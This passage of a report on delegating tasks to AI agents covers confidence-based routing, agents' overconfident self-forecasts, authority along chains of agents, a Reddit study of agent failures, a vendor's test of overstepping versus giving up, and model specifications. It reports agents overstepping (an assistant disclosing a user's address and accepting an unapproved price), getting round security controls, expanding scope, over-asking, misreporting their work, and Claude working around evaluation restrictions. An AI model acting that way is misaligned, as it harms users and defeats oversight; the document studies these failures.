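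The agent that receives a task states its confidence. The system also keeps a profile of each agent's past success rate in five kinds of work, such as mathematics and coding, and combines the two:

confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate

If the result is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise the other two rate themselves in the same way, and the one with the higher score takes over. If neither reaches 0.5, all three solve the task and vote, with more confident agents' votes counting for more.

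When the two signals differ by more than 0.3, the system raises the threshold by a fifth of the difference. For example, an agent that states 0.9 for a kind of task at which it has succeeded only 20 per cent of the time gets a combined score of 0.62. That would normally meet the threshold, but the gap of 0.7 raises the threshold to 0.64, so the task goes to the others.

After each task, the system moves the agent's recorded success rate a tenth of the way towards 1 if the answer was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. A rate of 0.80 becomes 0.82 after a success and 0.72 after a failure.

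Wang and Shu tested the system on 700 tasks that GPT-4 had written and two people had checked.

| Method | Correct | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 61.8% | 700 |
| One GPT-4 agent does everything | 65.3% | 700 |
| Fixed routing by keywords | 70.2% | 700 |
| AutoGen (agents discuss the task) | 73.7% | 1,456 |
| All three answer and vote | 77.1% | 2,100 |
| MetaCogAgent | 82.4% | 1,382 |

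The agents passed 218 tasks to other agents. They passed on 10.5 per cent of the easy tasks, 25.5 per cent of the medium ones, 41.5 per cent of the hard ones and 63 per cent of those that combined several kinds of work. Of the tasks passed on, 83.5 per cent went to an agent with higher accuracy than the first. This suggests that the agents usually chose sensible recipients, but it does not show how many tasks were solved only because they were passed on, since the first agent might have solved some of them anyway.

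### Does MetaCogAgent know itself?

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Wang and Shu also tested a version in which agents always did the tasks they received. Because no one acted on the self-ratings, this version should have performed like agents taking turns, which scored 61.8 per cent, but it scored 77.3 per cent. Three-quarters of MetaCogAgent's lead over turn-taking therefore appeared without any reassignment, and the paper does not explain why.

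The reported total of 1,382 calls is also puzzling. If each step is a separate call, rating and then carrying out 700 tasks already takes 1,400. Asking two other agents about each of the 218 reassigned tasks adds 436, for a total of 1,836. That would be more calls than AutoGen makes, even before counting any votes or the classifier that labels each task.

The paper reports that MetaCogAgent leads AutoGen by 13 points on tasks that combine several kinds of work, but its other figures imply scores of 74 and 71 per cent, a lead of three points. Every result comes from a single run.

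Even if the figures were sound, "self-awareness" would overstate what they show. The past success rates come from a record that the system keeps and updates by checking answers. Without the agents' stated confidence, the system still scored 78.1 per cent, so the agents' own judgement added 4.3 points. The comparison also lacks a simple dispatcher that uses the same record to send each task to the agent with the best results, which would show how much the agents' self-assessment adds. Learning to defer also uses past outcomes to allocate cases.

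It may not matter where the knowledge is kept. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that awareness of one's own thinking can arise from interactions within a system and need not be built into each model. By that standard, MetaCogAgent as a whole has a form of capability awareness. But its record depends on someone supplying the right answers. In most delegated work, nobody checks every result, and some failures are discovered months later.

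Asking other copies of the same model for a second opinion also has limits, because they may share its blind spots. Even different models can share blind spots. In 87 per cent of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models from different companies agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

### Should trust carry over to another task?

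In MetaCogAgent's profiles, trust earned in coding does not count towards trust in mathematics. Results from an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* support this caution. The leading models in the six fields it covered came from three different laboratories, so the best model for law was not necessarily the best for medicine.

An agent that does well on a task's practice examples may do worse on new cases of the same task. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. On most tasks, the agents could practise on example cases, and the researchers then scored their work on hidden ones. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, on a scale where 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result. Each model also forecast its hidden-case score from the log of its own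 run. These forecasts were 21 points too high on average, and the models predicted a drop of only 5.5 points from the examples to the hidden cases.

The largest forecasting errors came from two tasks in which programs had to work on unfamiliar data. One task was to detect faults from vibrations in new machines, and the other was to fill in cloud-covered parts of satellite images from new regions. The models forecast average scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33. In the fault-detection task, every program had scored perfectly on the practice data, so those scores could not be used to tell which programs were better.

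Across the whole benchmark, about half of the runs contained a warning that the work might not generalise. The forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the others, so a supervisor should not take a stated caveat as a sign that the agent has allowed for the risk. Agents given another hour and told to validate each change scored no better than those given only the hour, because they were still checking against the same examples.

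The models' ranking changed much less than their scores did between the examples and the hidden cases. The rank correlation was 0.96, though Gemini 4 Argon fell from fifth to eighth. An agent's record is therefore more useful for choosing between agents than for predicting its success rate on new work.

How far to carry trust over depends on how much the old and new tasks have in common. People in Xie and colleagues' drone experiment allowed for this, and a supervisor can do so with numbers by counting past results at a discount. As an invented example, an agent has succeeded at 45 of 50 spreadsheet tasks and now faces its first database task. The supervisor starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the record:

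| Weight given to the spreadsheet record | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Full | 46/52, or 88% |
| One-tenth | 5.5/7, or 79% |
| None | 1/2, or 50% |

With the 84 per cent threshold from the start of this report, the supervisor would delegate only if it counted the record in full. How much weight to give the record is a matter of judgement, but direct evidence soon makes that choice less important. If the agent then succeeds at ten low-risk database tasks in a row, the estimates become 90, 91 and 92 per cent with full, one-tenth and zero weight respectively.

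## AI agents in everyday use: when to ask, stop or hand back

An agent may be almost certain to succeed at something it has no permission to do. People now let AI agents write their email, shop for them and change their code. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Such an agent can easily send a message or delete a file, but it is often harder to tell whether the person has agreed to it.

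Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a summary from a company that makes an AI assistant, cites a user who let Meta's assistant Muse run a Facebook Marketplace listing for a day. The user reported that Muse gave a buyer his home address and agreed to a price he had never approved. Better self-prediction would not have prevented this, because Muse was well able to answer a buyer. Clauß wrote the drone agent's permissions into its planning rules, including the airfields it must not use, whereas an assistant usually gets a sentence or two of ordinary language and has to infer what else it is allowed to do.

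### Authority along a chain of agents

Limits are harder to track when agents hand work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a general scheme for this. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The parties, each of whom may be a person or an AI, have to settle their roles and limits, the intent behind the task and their grounds for trusting each other.

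Suppose someone asks an assistant to organise a conference trip. Under the scheme, the assistant divides the job into parts whose results it can check, and keeps dividing any part that is too vague. "Find a good hotel" might become "find three hotels within a kilometre of the venue for under £150 a night". The assistant then looks for agents with the right skills, enough time and an acceptable price.

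Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central register of agents would work on a large scale. They prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks and show digital certificates of their skills, so that the assistant does not have to rely on an agent's assessment of itself. A record of past successes is easier to manipulate than a certificate, because an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. The weak but cautious drones in Xie's experiment looked capable for the same reason.

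The hotel agent needs the dates and the venue, but not the traveller's inbox or bank card, so the assistant should pass on only the authority needed for this part of the job. Where mistakes would be serious, the permission should expire with the task, and a person may have to approve it first. The scheme also allows separate rules on who may pass permissions on, because an agent that can book a hotel may be a poor judge of which other agents should have access to a card.

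The assistant can check only the other agent's final result, or follow the work as it happens, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks. It may reassign a task if the other agent falls behind, overspends, fails a check or stops responding. Its response should depend on whether anyone can undo the damage. If a hotel search fails, the assistant can hand it straight to another agent, but if a payment fails, it should stop the work or bring in a person. Tomašev and colleagues foresee tasks being passed repeatedly between agents that are barely able to do them, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this.

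Each agent is responsible for everything it accepted, including the parts it passed on. If the hotel agent hires a third agent to compare prices, it has to check that agent's work and send the assistant a signed statement about it. The assistant relies on that statement instead of inspecting the third agent. The signature proves who vouched for the work, but the work may still be wrong. If one price comparison in ten is faulty and the hotel agent catches four faults in five, it will approve two faulty comparisons in every hundred it checks.

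Nobody could expect the traveller to audit a long chain like this, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks". These are points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

Tomašev and colleagues report no test of their proposed scheme. Some parts are supported by other research they cite, Fügener's and Hemmer's work on AI that passes tasks to people. But those experiments used single images with known answers and no chain of agents, so they offer no evidence about permissions or shared responsibility. The proposal that agents should get explicit confirmation before irreversible or consequential actions is simpler and easier to test.

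### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding agents or running language models. They looked for cases in which an agent didn't carry out a task the way the user expected. They left out cases in which the agent lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a programming problem. The study therefore can't show whether authority causes more trouble than lack of ability, but it describes in detail the problems that arise when ability is not the issue.

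A language model sorted the posts and found 4,367 that reported at least one failure, and 6,623 instances of failure in all. In a check against human labels, about 95 per cent of the failures it flagged were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the failures in the posts. Mittal and colleagues divide the failures into 23 categories in seven groups. The largest group, with 29 per cent of instances, concerns when agents stop and how much time and money they use. Failures to follow instructions or plans account for 27 per cent, misleading accounts of the work for 17 per cent and overstepping for 16 per cent. The remaining groups cover poor social conduct such as flattery, leaks of information, and meeting a target while missing its purpose.

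Eight of the categories concern overstepping or handing back at the wrong time.

| Category | What the agent does | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Works on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Premature termination | Hands the task back unfinished | 4.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
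| Security circumvention | Gets round a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Over-escalation | Asks when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Role boundary violation | Makes changes when its role was to advise, for example | 0.8% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Creates needless sub-agents or gives them too much authority | 0.6% |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask a question as about agents that asked a needless one. They also complained more than three times as often about agents that kept going too long as about agents that stopped too early. These ratios are based on what people choose to post, which may differ from what usually happens to them.

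In a survey, 73 experienced users each read short scenarios for five of the failure categories and said whether they had experienced such a failure. The ranking of categories by experience had almost no relation to their ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03). Unprompted memory was also a poor guide to experience, since only about half of the participants could describe a specific delegation failure of their own before seeing any scenarios.

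Participants also rated how serious each failure was, from 1 to 5. Circumventing security averaged 4.24, stopping early 2.35 and asking needlessly 1.93. On these ratings, an agent in doubt should ask. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they judged single incidents, whereas an agent may ask a needless question many times a day.

Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Five of the 17 people who rated security circumvention had experienced it, as far as they knew. If an agent disables a check and then finishes the job, its user may not notice, and so not report it. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had only read about it, perhaps because experience had taught them how to deal with it. One participant now reviews every code change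 before saving it instead of relying on the agent's summary.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent, while the share about stopping and resource use rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, which left more room for waste.

### Overstepping and giving up in one test

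*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company Wajo tested its own assistant, Fo, and several alternatives. Wajo measured overstepping and giving up in the same simulated world, because an agent can avoid overstepping by doing nothing and can avoid giving up by never stopping to ask.

The simulated world contained businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and people who wrote back. It had 60 traps. In one kind, the user says something like "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user has not approved for sending. The assistant should ask before sending it, and the simulated user then says no. In the matched control, the user says yes and the message has to go out, so an assistant that refused everything would fail. Another 104 errands tested persistence through setbacks, such as a vendor who never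 replies or a discount that appears only at the checkout. Every system attempted each task three times.

Fo consists of a language model and a "harness" of instructions, tools and checks. Some of these checks are guardrails, which can hold a message or payment before it goes out. The comparison included Fo without guardrails, three language models with the same tools but only one sentence of instructions, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant.

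| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User's replies per trap run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | not recorded |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 |

Fo did better on both measures, although its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in completed errands could be due to chance. Fo made most of the gain without the guardrails. Adding them raised the share of trap runs without a violation by six points, which was not statistically significant.

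In the transcripts, the assistant with guardrails still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the software held each message and the assistant asked the user. Where no guardrail applied, as when someone proposed a meeting, Fo committed the user just as readily as the version without guardrails. The restraint therefore came partly from software outside the model. Such software covers only the situations its designers foresaw, and it can also block what the user wants. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates.

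Fo's failures were also milder. According to Wajo, 6 per cent of Fo's errands ended in a mistake, compared with 11 to 24 per cent for the three models and 32 per cent for OpenClaw. Most of Fo's other failures left an errand unfinished, which is usually easier to fix than a wrong booking.

But asking takes up the user's time. Compared with Claude Opus 5.5, Fo prevented about 19 violations per 100 trap runs but drew 40 more replies from the user. On the controls, it drew 26 more replies per 100 runs. If one request in ten were a trap, 100 requests would bring about 27 extra replies and prevent about two violations, or roughly 14 replies for each violation prevented. The earlier illustration of refusals assigned a penalty of 1 to a question, 40 to a severe failure and 4 to a mild one. With those penalties, the extra replies are worth it to prevent a severe failure but not a mild one. The estimate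 is rough because the simulated user also replied to progress reports.

Wajo tested its own product, using tasks and grading rules it had written. Twelve of the 60 traps are regression cases, which developers normally write to check that an old fault has not returned, so Fo may have had an advantage on them. Wajo's researchers also reviewed every violation by hand and judged that none of Fo's ten was a clear harm, compared with 15 to 34 clear harms for each of the three models. People with no stake in the product would need to repeat that review. Wajo plans to publish the simulated world, tasks and graders, which would let them do so.

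OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo, which explains some of its unfinished errands. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11 per cent of the time, but Olieslagers and colleagues excluded the runs in which this changed a grade.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Data from real use can show how often people put up with questions, though not whether the questions were good ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.)

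Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions went ahead before anyone interrupted.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude may also have asked more often because complex tasks offer more occasions to ask. The table lists the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude itself.

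| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
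| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half the times Claude stopped, it was trying to find out what the user wanted. It was asking for approval only 11 per cent of the time, though automatic approval and the product's own permission prompts probably reduce its need to ask. Users' second most common reason for interrupting Claude matches the Reddit complaints about agents that keep going too long.

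If an agent asks for approval at every step, people may start to approve by habit, which defeats the purpose of asking. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real". Tomašev and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when a step is uncertain or critical.

Anthropic's data suggest that asking only before irreversible actions could be practical. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, so an agent would ask about once in every 125 actions. But Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions, and half of them came from software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it. An assistant that handles email and payments would reach irreversible steps much more often.

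### What companies tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what someone wants. Models should also be truthful about what they do and what they are uncertain about.

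Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Both companies therefore leave many decisions about when to ask to the model's judgement, whereas the Munich drone agent stopped under fixed conditions. A model using its own judgement can handle requests its designers did not foresee, but users are less able to predict when it will stop.

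In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Model Spec much like the old one. He argues that many of its new examples have such overdetermined answers that they give a model little guidance in difficult cases. The instruction "See what Dana thinks" is a difficult case because a model trying to follow the user's intent could reasonably either send the draft or ask first.

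Models may also keep going when they reach an explicit limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

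Wajo's errands reward an agent for finding another way when its first attempt fails. Most users would want that if a restaurant had no table at seven, but the same persistence is a fault when the obstacle is a page reserved for members. The agent therefore has to work out whether an obstacle is a practical difficulty or a limit that somebody set on purpose. If it can't tell, it can hand the task back and name the obstacle, as Clauß's agent did with a closed corridor.
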